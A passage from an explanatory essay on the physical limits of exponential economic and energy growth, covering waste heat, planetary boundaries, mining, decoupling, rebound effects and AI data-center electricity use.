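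How much farmland people could lose depends on what they eat and who feeds them. About a third of the calories in the world's crops go to animals, so people could give up some fields by eating less meat. They could even survive without farms if factories made their food, but they would depend entirely on whoever ran the factories. Eight billion people need about 0.8 terawatts of food energy. If factories could turn a tenth of their electricity into food energy, they would use 8 terawatts, a little over a thousandth of what solar panels on all land would supply.

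### From doublings to years

The next table shows how many years of steady growth it would take to reach each of these limits. At 2 percent a year, close to the average since 1965, energy use doubles every 35 years. At 15 percent, about the recent rate for data centers, it doubles every five years. At 100 percent, roughly the pace Binder calculated for automated industry, it doubles every year.

| Starting point | Limit | Doublings | Years at 2% | Years at 15% | Years at 100% |
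|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All energy use (20 terawatts) | Panels cover all cropland | 5.0 | 175 | 25 | 5 |
| | Panels cover all land | 8.2 | 290 | 41 | 8 |
| | 6 degrees from waste heat | 9.0 | 320 | 45 | 9 |
| | 12 degrees from waste heat | 10.1 | 350 | 50 | 10 |
| Data centers alone (0.055 terawatts) | Panels cover all cropland | 13.5 | 470 | 67 | 14 |
| | Panels cover all land | 16.7 | 590 | 83 | 17 |
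| | 6 degrees from waste heat | 17.5 | 610 | 87 | 18 |
| | 12 degrees from waste heat | 18.6 | 650 | 92 | 19 |

The land rows assume that industry runs entirely on solar power, and the heat rows assume that it runs on fuels. The land rows slightly overstate the land needed because they start from all energy use. Engines and power plants waste much of the energy in fuel, so an electric economy could do the same work with perhaps half as much energy, which would allow about one more doubling. For data centers, the heat rows count only the electricity they use. If nuclear plants supplied that electricity, their waste heat would cause both temperatures to be reached about one and a half doublings sooner.

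The starting point matters little when growth is fast. Data centers use less than a three-hundredth of the world's energy, but if their use doubled every year, they would reach any of these limits only eight or nine years later than total world energy use growing at the same rate. At 2 percent annual growth, the gap would be about three centuries.

### Two estimates of when the oceans would boil

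Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that waste heat could bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They start from all the energy the world uses, about 20 terawatts, and let it grow at the 15 percent rate of data centers. The time is

t = k ÷ r = 10 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 67 years

where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of how many times energy use has to multiply. A k of 10 means about 22,000 times. This matches a planet that starts at around −18 °C, which is how cold Earth would be without its greenhouse effect. Starting from the real average of 15 °C, energy use has to multiply only about 11,000 times, and the estimate falls to 62 years.

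Applying AI's growth rate to all energy use has a larger effect. The energy used by cars, furnaces and home heating is not growing by 15 percent a year, and Nachtrieb and Smith do not expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else until around 2050. If only data centers' energy use grew at 15 percent a year, their formula would give about 100 years.

Boiling is also a poor measure of what people could survive. With a limit of 12 degrees of warming, and starting from data centers alone, the formula gives about 86 years. The estimate's starting point puts the danger too soon and its use of boiling puts it too late, so the two effects partly cancel out. All these dates still depend on 15 percent growth lasting for most of a century.

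Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation of energy supplies leaves out climate change, and fusion continues until the oceans run out of deuterium, a form of hydrogen used as fuel, in 2200. By their own heat calculation, nobody would be alive by then. The simulation does show that a fuel shortage would not protect people, because seawater contains enough deuterium to supply the world's present energy use for about 25 billion years.

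In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Naudé (2026) puts the limit, when the oceans would boil, at about 26 years after the invention of a superintelligence. Naudé assumes that the economy would then grow by 35 percent a year and that energy use would grow 0.9 times as fast. Energy use would therefore grow by 31.5 percent a year, but Naudé uses 35 percent in the calculation. With the correct figure, the oceans would boil after about 30 years, a number Naudé also gives elsewhere in the paper.

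Naudé acknowledges that Earth would become too hot for people long before its oceans boiled. With the same starting point and 31.5 percent growth, the simple equation gives 6 degrees of warming after about 20 years and 12 degrees after about 22. Because temperatures would rise so quickly by then, setting the limit at what people could survive, rather than at boiling oceans, changes the timeline less than it might seem.

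The weak point is the 35 percent growth rate, which Naudé assumes rather than calculates from what machines can build. Binder's figures suggest that automated industry might grow even faster once it had the right mix of factories, though the first doubling of electricity alone could take about four years. Naudé's figure of 26 years reasonably illustrates what very fast growth would do, but it isn't evidence that such growth would follow the invention of a superintelligence.

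### Whether growth would last that long

Calculations like these show that energy use on Earth cannot keep doubling forever, but not whether the growth would stop before it killed people. Tom Murphy, a physicist at UC San Diego, calculated that growth at the historical rate would bring Earth's surface to boiling in just over 400 years. Murphy's point is that the growth has to end. UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits* reports that Murphy does not consider the boiling scenario realistic or offer it as a prediction.

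Past data do not show whether world energy use is growing exponentially or linearly. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) found that exponential growth of 2 percent a year and linear growth of about 0.24 terawatts a year fit the data from 1965 to 2024 equally well. If exponential growth continued, solar panels meeting all the world's energy needs would cover an area equal to its cropland in about 175 years. With linear growth, that would take about 2,500 years, and waste heat would take more than 40,000 years to cause 6 degrees of warming.

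Both curves also describe an economy that needs people to run its factories, so neither shows how fast automated industry would grow.

Many things could slow the growth before heat does. Nachtrieb and Smith mention higher electricity prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of human writing to train AI on, although a shortage of writing would not stop a solar factory. Materials could also run short. Binder's plastic-film panels would use up the known reserves of iodine before they supplied 100 terawatts, which is less than two and a half doublings above present energy use. Industry could get more iodine from seawater, but at a higher price.

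Balbi and Lingam see three possible paths for a civilization whose energy use grows exponentially. It can keep growing until it makes its planet uninhabitable, slow down or stop, or move its energy use into space. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) describes ten detailed scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now. In half of them energy use has stopped growing, and in one of the others AI expands into space at 1 percent a year. The paper finds that all ten use less energy than the sunlight available to them. The scenarios show that a technological society could plausibly last without overheating its planet, but they don't measure how likely that is, because their writers chose what to include.

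Because machines tolerate much more heat than people do, automated industry could also keep growing past the point that people could survive. A legal cap on heat would have to take effect well before the danger was obvious. In the simple equation, if an industry runs on fuels and doubles every year, the warming it causes is about 3 degrees one year before it reaches 6 degrees, and only about 1.5 degrees the year before that.

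## What planetary boundaries show about Earth's tolerance for industry

If people used ten times as much energy as they do now, the waste heat would warm Earth by only about a tenth of a degree, according to the simple equation. But industry also clears forests, diverts water and changes the air, and these effects could harm people long before the heat did. The planetary boundaries framework is the best-known attempt to measure such pressures together. Each boundary is a proposed safe limit on one human pressure on the Earth system, such as carbon dioxide or forest loss.

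### Nine processes and their limits

The environmental scientist Johan Rockström and 28 colleagues proposed the planetary boundaries framework in 2009. Their standard was the Holocene, the period of stable climate that began about 11,700 years ago, when people developed farming and cities. They chose nine processes that help keep Earth in that state and that people are changing. Will Steffen and colleagues revised the limits in 2015, and Katherine Richardson and colleagues did so again in 2023.

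Each process has one or two control variables, which are measurable signs of its condition. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar et al., 2025) gives two thresholds for each variable. The first is the planetary boundary, and values on its safe side are in the "safe operating space". Values between the two thresholds are in a zone of increasing risk. Severe and irreversible damage becomes a strong possibility past the second threshold.

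People had crossed three of the nine planetary boundaries by 2009, four by 2015 and six by 2023, according to *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene*. The newest assessment, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), puts the total at seven. Four are in the high-risk zone (climate, living things, nutrients and synthetic substances), according to *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026).

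The 2026 values below come from Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), part of an interactive companion to the assessment. The limits come from Sakschewski and colleagues. For forest, ocean acidity and ozone, a lower number is worse.

| Process | Control variable | 2026 value | Boundary | High-risk line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 426 | 350 | 450 |
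| | Extra heating from human activity (watts per square meter) | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Loss of living things | Plant growth that people take (percent of pre-industrial growth) | 21 | 10 | 20 |
| | Extinctions per million species per year | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Land | Original forest that remains (percent) | 64 | 75 | 54 |
| Fresh water | Land with disturbed river flow (percent) | 22.6 | 12.9 | 50 |
| | Land with disturbed soil moisture (percent) | 22 | 12.4 | 50 |
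| Nutrients | Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 165 | 62 | 82 |
| | Mined phosphorus spread on cropland (million tonnes a year) | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.2 |
| Ocean acidification | How easily shells form in surface water (aragonite saturation) | 2.85 | 2.86 | 2.75 |
| Synthetic substances | Chemicals released without adequate safety tests (percent) | No figure | 0 | None |
| Haze | Difference between hemispheres (optical depth) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
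| Ozone layer | Average thickness (Dobson units) | 286 | 277 | 263 |

### What a crossed boundary means

Crossing a planetary boundary makes harmful environmental change more likely but does not trigger it at once, according to Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026). Scientists set the boundaries well short of the points where they thought an environmental process might change abruptly. *Sounding the Alarm* notes that nobody knows exactly how large this safety margin is.

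Some writers give the boundaries a stronger meaning. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* treats them as markers beyond which the consequences for human survival could be irreversible. The history of the freshwater boundary counts against treating the boundaries as points of no return for humanity. People crossed that boundary around the mid-20th century, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Freshwater change*, and the world's population has more than tripled since.

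People also lived outside Holocene conditions for most of their history. They survived the last ice age, when the world was about 6 °C colder, but there were only a few million of them and they did not farm. The boundaries therefore show how far Earth is moving from the conditions that have fed large societies, not how much change would kill everyone.

The absence of a disaster so far is only weak reassurance, because some damage arrives late. Ice sheets and frozen ground respond over centuries, so human activity can make their loss unavoidable long before it is visible.

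Niklas Kitzmann, the lead editor of the 2026 assessment, told Live Science in *'We're rapidly running out of time'* that doctors would send a patient with such a blood test straight to intensive care. The comparison fits the number of bad readings, but doctors know which blood values are deadly because they have treated millions of patients, and scientists have no such record for planets like Earth.

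### Disputes over where the lines belong

Critics object that a single global limit makes little sense for a process whose effects are local. Fertilizer from farms in Iowa feeds a dead zone in the Gulf of Mexico, while a farmer on poor soil elsewhere may need more fertilizer. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Biogeochemical flows* describes nutrient use as rising sharply in Asia and too low in parts of Africa and Oceania.

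In 2012 the Breakthrough Institute, a California research center that favors technological answers to environmental problems, argued that six of the nine processes have no global threshold. The ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm raised a similar objection about biodiversity in 2018 and warned that the idea of a safe limit could encourage harmful policies.

Rockström and colleagues replied that the framework had never required every process to have a global tipping point. Many local losses can add up to a worldwide one, and a process can weaken gradually. Steffen's 2015 update had already added regional limits, and Sakschewski and colleagues map freshwater limits by river basin. Haze, for example, is within its global limit, but in South Asia it measures 0.32, above the regional limit of 0.25, and is weakening the monsoon. Regional limits answer much of the objection, but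 they also make the headline count of seven out of nine less informative.

The lines also depend on how much risk people are willing to accept, which measurement cannot settle. Rockström and colleagues acknowledged this in 2009 and chose the cautious end of each uncertain range. The two climate variables show how much this choice matters. Carbon dioxide has not reached its high-risk line, while total heating is more than twice the level of its high-risk line.

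Revising a boundary can also change how many count as crossed. The 2023 update set the minimum safe level for the ocean acidification boundary at about 2.75. Sakschewski and colleagues raised it to 2.86 after new estimates of the pre-industrial ocean. Their reading of 2.84 therefore made it the seventh boundary crossed, though the same reading would have been safe under the 2023 boundary. They also report existing shell damage in some marine animals, so the concern doesn't rest on the revision alone.

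Similarly, the figure for remaining forest rose from 59 percent in the 2025 edition to 64 percent in the 2026 data. Forests can't regrow that fast, so new data or methods probably explain most of the difference. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) warns that a value can change "because the science moved rather than because the planet did".

### A tenfold expansion of industry

Suppose industrial output grew tenfold, a little over three doublings, with today's methods and no change in population or diet. Some planetary boundaries would come under much more pressure than others.

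**Carbon dioxide.** People released greenhouse gases equivalent to 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). About 38 billion tonnes of this was carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, so a tenfold expansion on fossil fuels would release about 380 billion tonnes a year. Each 7.8 billion tonnes that stays in the air raises the concentration by one part per million, and about half of what people emit now stays there:

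380 ÷ 7.8 × 0.5 ≈ 24 parts per million a year

Carbon dioxide would pass its high-risk line within about a year. Health Policy Watch's *Planet on course to permanently breach 1.5°C* reports that, from the start of 2026, people could emit another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The expanded industry would emit that much in about four months. At the IPCC's central estimate of 0.45 °C of warming per trillion tonnes, it would warm the planet by about 1 °C every six years.

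Even this may be too optimistic, because forests and soils could absorb a smaller share of emissions as the climate warms. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that the scientists behind the latest assessment asked whether current models overestimate how well these sinks will keep absorbing carbon.

A tenfold expansion on solar power would need about 200 terawatts. Binder's plastic-film panels, which produce 40 watts per square meter, would have to cover 5 million square kilometers to supply that much. Desert and other barren land could hold all of them. If owners cleared forests for the panels instead, forest cover would fall from 64 to about 56 percent of its original area, close to the high-risk line.

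**Fresh water.** Industry now withdraws about 700 of the 4,000 cubic kilometers of fresh water that people take each year. If industry withdrew ten times as much, the total would rise to about 10,300 cubic kilometers. Solar power would avoid much of the increase, because roughly half of industry's withdrawals go to cooling power plants. Factories also return much of the water they use.

Industry could also use desalinated seawater. At 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, desalinating 7,000 cubic kilometers a year would take about 2.8 terawatts, a little over 1 percent of the expanded energy supply. Pumping the water inland would take more energy. A rich industry could spare most rivers at a modest cost, but a company that can take river water for free has no reason to pay for desalination.

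A tenfold expansion of industry would not require ten times as much fertilizer, because factories don't add to the demand for food. But burning fuel also adds to nitrogen pollution, because hot flames turn nitrogen from the air into polluting gases. Combustion now converts about 30 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, so without better controls, a tenfold expansion on fossil fuels would convert 300 million, nearly five times the boundary for farming. Solar power avoids this pollution, but if panels replaced cropland, farmers would have to grow more food on each remaining field, probably with more fertilizer.

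People have introduced over 350,000 synthetic chemicals, many of them untested, according to Globaïa (2026). Changing the source of energy would not fix this, and solar power would add some toxic materials of its own. At 200 terawatts, Binder's panels would contain about 12 million tonnes of lead, or 2.4 grams per square meter. Their design requires owners to replace the film every year. If all the lead from ten years of panels leaked into the top 10 centimeters of soil, it would bring the soil to about 200 milligrams of lead per kilogram. At that level, the US Environmental Protection Agency advises a closer look at soil around homes. Collecting and recycling the film would prevent most of this contamination.

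A solar-powered industry would therefore avoid most of the carbon dioxide, ocean acidification and haze, but it would still involve mining, untested chemicals and demand for land.

### Mining

Mines dig up about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, according to Binder. Machines crush the ore to powder, and chemicals separate out the copper minerals. Nearly everything else becomes tailings, a sludge that mines usually store behind dams. The collapse of a tailings dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, killed 270 people in 2019.

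The 200 tonnes leave out waste rock, which miners remove to reach the ore. Nassar and colleagues at the US Geological Survey included it in 2022 and estimated about 500 tonnes of rock per tonne of copper. The world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, so mining ten times as much would mean moving about 115 billion tonnes of rock annually. The amount of rock per tonne of copper would probably rise as companies used up the richest ores.

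Binder's panels would need about 177 million tonnes of copper at 200 terawatts, nearly eight years of mining at the present rate. Owners would have to recycle almost all the metal or mine a similar amount again every year.

Copper mines use roughly 70 cubic meters of water per tonne of metal. Mining ten times as much copper would take about 16 cubic kilometers a year, a tiny share of the world's water use. But Chile produces nearly a quarter of the world's copper, much of it in the Atacama Desert, where mines and villages draw on the same scarce water.

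Mines themselves take up little land. Using satellite images, Maus and colleagues mapped about 102,000 square kilometers of mining land in 2022, and Tang and Werner mapped about 66,000 in 2023. Even the larger figure is less than 0.1% of Earth's land, and ten times that area would still be far smaller than the area the solar panels covered.

The pollution reaches much further. In 2023 Macklin and colleagues estimated in *Science* that 23 million people live on floodplains contaminated with waste from past and present metal mines. The figure comes from a model of how far metals travel down rivers, and it doesn't measure how many of those people have become ill. Metals stay in river mud for centuries, so new mines would add to the contamination left by old ones.

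New mines would also affect some groups far more than others. Owen and colleagues found that more than half of about 5,100 projects for minerals used in clean energy were on or near the land of Indigenous peoples. A switch from coal to solar power could make displacement more likely for these communities.

### Living behind technical protection

If natural systems stopped providing clean air, water and food, people with enough money could buy some replacements, and the first ones would be cheap. A room filter that removes smoke costs a few hundred dollars. Desalinated water costs about a dollar per cubic meter, so a year of drinking and washing water for one person might cost $40.

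Food is much harder to protect. Growing one person's diet takes around 1,000 cubic meters of water a year, most of which now falls as rain. Growing it indoors also means replacing the Sun. If lamps turn 65 percent of their electricity into light and crops turn 4 percent of that light into food, which is optimistic, providing a person's 100 watts of food energy takes

100 ÷ (0.65 × 0.04) ≈ 3,800 watts

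At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to grow one person's food under lamps would cost about $1,700 a year, not counting the building, cooling or labor. Nearly half the world's people live on less than about $3,000 a year. Lamps for everyone would use about 31 terawatts, more than one and a half times the world's current energy use. An industry ten times larger than today's could feed everyone this way with about 15 percent of its energy.

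Replacing the air too is even harder. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves for two years inside Biosphere 2, a glass-covered complex in Arizona with its own farm, forest and small ocean. Soil microbes consumed oxygen faster than plants could replace it, so oxygen fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent over 16 months, and the operators had to pump more in. The pollinating insects died, and the crew grew only about four-fifths of their food. Construction cost about $150 million, or nearly $19 million per person.

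That was a first attempt, and automated industry could probably build something cheaper and more reliable. The International Space Station already recycles nearly all its water, but its food and spare parts come from Earth. Even a well-designed shelter would need replacement filters, pumps and lamps from the industry outside.

Protecting some people can also make conditions worse for others. Air conditioners move heat from bedrooms into the street, and in simulations of Phoenix, Arizona, they warmed the night air by more than 1 °C in some places. Sealed farms would compete with everyone else for electricity. Factory owners with such protection would lose their own reason to limit pollution.

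## Whether efficiency can outrun growth in an AI-driven economy

A larger industry would put less pressure on people if it made each product with less energy, land and ore. Companies have often done this. The first all-aluminum drink cans weighed 85 grams, and today's weigh about 13. But savings like these reduce industry's total use of these resources only if they come faster than output grows.

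### How fast efficiency has to improve

The total amount of a resource that an economy uses is

total use = output × use per unit of output

If output grows by a fraction g in a year and use per unit falls by a fraction e, total use changes by a factor of

(1 + g) × (1 − e)

If output grows by a fraction g each year and resource use per unit of output falls by a fraction e, total use falls only if e is greater than g ÷ (1 + g). With growth of 3 percent a year, use per unit has to fall by more than 2.9 percent a year. If output doubles every year, it has to fall by more than half every year. After ten years of doubling, industry would have to make each product with less than a thousandth of the original energy or land.

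Economists call it relative decoupling when resource use grows more slowly than output, and absolute decoupling when total resource use falls while output rises. Relative decoupling can still leave people with less land, even when efficiency improves quickly. If output doubled every year and land use per unit fell by 40 percent a year, the total area industry covered would still grow by 20 percent a year.

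Some processes cannot even halve their resource use. Fruehan and colleagues calculated in 2000 that making a tonne of liquid iron from ore takes at least 9.8 billion joules, and blast furnaces already used only 13 to 14 billion. An ideal solar panel could turn only about 68 percent of ordinary sunlight into electricity, a little over three times as much as today's panels, so better panels could double the power from the same land once, but not twice.

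Recycling would help less than it does now. In an economy that doubles every year, scrap from machines that last ten years would supply only about a thousandth of the material needed for current production. But half of all machines would be less than a year old, so better designs would spread much faster than they do today.

### What economies have achieved so far

The broadest survey of the evidence is a two-part review from 2020. In the first part, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) narrowed 11,609 references to 835 articles. In the second, *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use*, the same team (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) compared the results. They looked only at what had already happened in whole countries or the world, not at forecasts.

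Researchers have found that relative decoupling is common for materials and carbon dioxide, but lasting absolute decoupling is rare. In Austria, for example, GDP rose by 250 percent between 1960 and 2000, while material use rose by 175 percent. Spain did not manage even relative decoupling between 1980 and 2000, when its GDP grew by 74 percent and its material use by 79 percent.

The review also covers useful exergy, which is roughly the energy that does the job a user wants, such as turning a wheel or heating a room. Economies have rarely decoupled from it. They have mostly saved primary energy by wasting less of it before it does that job, and those savings run out as waste approaches zero. Replacing gasoline engines with electric motors saves a lot of energy this way, but a country can make that switch only once. The energy crisis of 2026 is speeding up the switch, according to Evans (2026)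 at Carbon Brief.

The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* reports that global material use rose from about 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 107 billion in 2024, or 2.3 percent a year. World output grew by about 3 percent a year in that period, so material use per unit of output fell by about 0.7 percent a year, a quarter of the rate that absolute decoupling would have required. Without new policies, the report projects that material use in 2060 will be 60 percent above its 2020 level.

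World energy demand grew less than half as fast as economic output in 2025, but electricity demand grew by 3 percent, about as fast as output. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts electricity demand growth of 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027. Part of this growth comes from electricity replacing fuel in cars and heating.

The best examples of absolute decoupling involve carbon dioxide. Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, examined 36 high-income countries from 2013 to 2019. They counted the emissions from making imported goods and required GDP to rise every year, to exclude emissions cuts caused by recession. Eleven countries qualified, and their emissions fell by an average of 1.6 percent a year. At their existing rates, they would take an average of 223 years to cut emissions by 95 percent.

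Vogel and Hickel conclude that this growth should not be called green. Under their standard, each country gets a share of the world's remaining carbon budget in proportion to its population, which would have required emissions cuts of 30 percent a year by 2025. Dividing the budget differently could allow slower cuts, but 223 years would be too slow for almost any climate goal.

In the same data, the United Kingdom cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 5.3 percent a year, which would offset economic growth of only up to 5.6 percent a year. If its economy had doubled every year with the same efficiency gains, its emissions would have grown by 89 percent a year.

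Fast-growing economies can improve efficiency faster than this record suggests, though not fast enough to reduce their total use. Between 1980 and 2000, China's energy use per unit of output fell by almost 5 percent a year, but its economy grew more than sixfold, so its total energy use still grew about two and a half times.

### McAfee's case for dematerialization

Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more optimistic. In *More from Less* (2019), he argues that the United States has begun to dematerialize, using less material in total while its economy grows. By 2015, American use of steel was 15 percent below its peak, of aluminum 32 percent, and of copper 40 percent. Of 72 resources that the US Geological Survey tracks, McAfee counts only six whose use had not yet peaked.

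McAfee argues that materials cost money, so competing companies look for ways to use less of them, and computers help. The same motive would apply in automated industry. But companies have this motive only for things they pay for, and McAfee accepts that externalities such as pollution need public pressure and government action.

Critics object that the metal figures leave out much of the metal Americans use. The figures count imported steel bars and sheets but not the steel inside an imported washing machine. In 2015 Wiedmann and colleagues traced materials through world trade for 186 countries and found that a 10 percent rise in GDP went with a 6 percent rise in the materials used to make what a country consumes. In the United States and several other rich economies, use of those materials had grown about as fast as GDP.

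These estimates depend on models of what each traded product contains, and American factories raised their output during much of the decline in metal use, so imports probably do not explain all of it. But the world as a whole cannot import materials, and its material use has more than tripled since 1970. The American figures show that a rich country can need less metal at home, but they give little reason to expect the same from an industry whose main product is more machines.

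### Jevons and the rebound effect

Efficiency can also encourage growth. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically would reduce its consumption. Scottish ironworks had cut the coal they burned per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal use had risen tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Their iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. Railways and other new uses would have raised demand for iron anyway, so Jevons's figures do not show how much of the increase came from efficiency.

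Economists call the part of a saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use the rebound effect. Above 100 percent, when total use rises, it is known as the Jevons effect. Whether that happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If efficiency improves by a factor of k and the price falls by the same factor, buyers want k^ε times as much, and resource use is multiplied by

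k^ε ÷ k = k^(ε − 1)

Total use therefore rises if ε is greater than 1. Suppose a translation service uses 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, electricity is its only cost, and new software halves the electricity needed per page.

| Price elasticity (ε) | Pages translated | Electricity used (megawatt-hours) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 707 | 41 percent |
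| 1 | Twice as many | 1,000 | 100 percent |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | 1,414 | 183 percent |

The condition is harder to meet when the resource is a small part of the cost. If electricity made up only 10 percent of the price of a page, halving the electricity used per page would make pages 5 percent cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, customers would order only 8 percent more pages, so total electricity use would fall by 46 percent.

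Rebound usually cancels part of an energy saving. Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in 2021 and concluded that economy-wide rebound may wipe out more than half of the energy savings from better efficiency. Such estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe the same economy without the efficiency improvement.

### Energy per prompt and total electricity

AI is a good test because its efficiency is improving very fast. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports the power Google's machines drew while answering text prompts to its Gemini assistant. The measurement includes processors, memory, idle backup machines and cooling, but excludes training, outside networks and users' devices. The median prompt took 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television and one thirty-third of the figure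 a year earlier. Better models cut energy use per prompt 23-fold, and busier machines accounted for most of the remaining reduction.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, in May (watt-hours) | About 8 | 0.24 |
| Electricity used by Google's data centers (terawatt-hours) | 30.8 | 42 |
| Electricity used by all data centers (terawatt-hours) | 415 | 485 |

Energy per prompt fell by 97 percent while Google's total electricity use rose by more than a third. TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before* gives the 2024 figure for the company's data centers and puts their 2020 use at 14.4 terawatt-hours. The 2025 figure is from S&P Global (2026).

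Ordinary prompts cannot explain the increase. At 0.24 watt-hours each, the extra 11 terawatt-hours would have been enough to answer about 130 billion prompts a day, or 16 for every person on Earth. Most of the new demand must have come from other work, such as training models, making video, running long tasks and serving companies that rent Google's computers. Elsworth and colleagues also chose a median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, so their figure reveals little about the heaviest prompts.

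The comparison shows that efficiency did not stop growth at Google, but it does not prove a Jevons effect. Proving one would require knowing how much electricity Google would have used if its software had not improved. There is some reason to expect strong rebound, because better software saves machine time as well as electricity. Elsworth and colleagues report that each prompt took far less of both, and computers cost more than the power they use. The price of an answer can therefore fall almost as fast as its energy use, as in the translation example.

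Google says it is working to "decouple AI's growth from its associated environmental impact". It has partly succeeded with carbon. Emissions from its electricity fell by 3 percent in 2025 even though its power demand rose by 37 percent, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). But its total emissions rose by 18 percent, mainly because of chip and server manufacturing.

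The electricity figure also depends on how Google counts. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* lists 2.8 million tonnes of emissions from purchased energy after crediting Google's contracts for clean power, and 15.1 million tonnes based on the grids that supply its buildings. Neither figure measures the land that wind and solar farms use.

The pattern is similar worldwide. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while electricity use in AI-focused data centers grew by 50 percent in 2025. If all that electricity had gone to one unchanging kind of task, the number of tasks would have risen 15-fold:

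15 × 0.1 = 1.5

The number of users only tripled. Some of the difference came from people using AI more, and some from new kinds of work. Video generation, step-by-step reasoning and tasks that AI agents carry out on their own can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. By contrast, if simple AI answers replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year.

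The IEA expects electricity use in AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. Its 2025 report, *Energy demand from AI*, projects that with faster efficiency improvements in hardware and software, data centers would use about 970 terawatt-hours in 2035 instead of 1,200. That lower figure is still twice as much as in 2025.

AI could also save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3 percent of final energy use, if companies adopted them widely. It also expects economic growth from AI to raise energy demand by 1 to 4 percent, so the two effects could roughly cancel. But the demand estimate assumes that most of the growth comes from office work in rich countries. Robots that built mines and factories would need much more energy per dollar of output.

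Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford warned in 2025 that efficiency alone will not ensure that AI's environmental harm falls. They point to both extra use of AI and indirect rebound, in which a company might, for example, spend the money it saves with AI on more deliveries or flights. They argue for studying these effects together but do not measure their size, so their paper supports caution about promised savings more than any particular forecast.

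### When machines are the main buyers

Human wants can limit rebound. A family with a more efficient furnace may keep the house a little warmer, but only until it is comfortable. Cheaper grain eventually stops raising demand because people eat only so much. If machines bought most of what industry made, this limit might disappear, because a growing industry could always use cheaper steel to build more machines.

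The earlier example of an economy with only steel mills and workshops shows how this could happen. Each machine took 5 tons of steel, and the number of machines doubled every year. Suppose a better design halves the steel per machine to 2.5 tons. The economy then needs only a third of its machines in the mills and can put the other two-thirds in the workshops, where each builds two more a year. Its growth rate rises from 100 percent a year to 133 percent.

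| Year | Steel used with the old design (tons) | Steel used with the new design (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 3,333 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7,778 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 18,148 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 42,346 |

By the fourth year, the more efficient economy uses more steel, and the gap keeps widening. The owners reinvest everything, so any saving turns into faster growth, and steel use rises even though nobody in the example wants steel for its own sake.

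Machines need not use every efficiency gain to expand. An AI with a limited goal, such as running a city's trains, would have no use for endless cheap steel. Human owners could also spend their savings on things that take few resources. The danger comes from buyers who turn every saving into more capacity, and competition might favor them.

### Growth without more hardware

Some economists reply that economic growth need not require more physical resources. A better program can be worth much more than an old one while running on the same computer. If demand from AI systems were mainly for proofs, designs or simulated worlds, their economy might keep growing inside a fixed number of data centers. Similarly, output keeps growing in Trammell and Korinek's model even though the supply of land is fixed.

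In a 2012 essay, *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, the physicist Tom Murphy objected to the idea that the economy could keep growing after energy use stopped growing. Energy would become a vanishing share of spending. Suppose the world spends 8 percent of its income on energy. If income doubled ten times while energy use and prices stayed the same, that share would fall below 0.01 percent, and one fairly rich buyer could purchase the whole supply. Murphy finds this absurd and concludes that economic growth must eventually end too.

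However, buyers would probably bid up the price of energy, so energy could keep a large share of spending while its quantity stayed fixed. This answers Murphy's objection, but it could price people out of energy just as rising rents could price them out of food.

Physics also limits how much computing a fixed energy supply can do. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that chips of the present type could become about 200 times more efficient. That is fewer than eight doublings, so an economy whose computing needs doubled every year would use up the improvement in less than eight years.

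A deeper limit applies to any computer that erases information. At temperature T, erasing one bit releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A leading AI chip now uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one calculation. If each calculation had to erase 1,000 bits, efficiency could improve by a factor of about 240,000, or 18 doublings.

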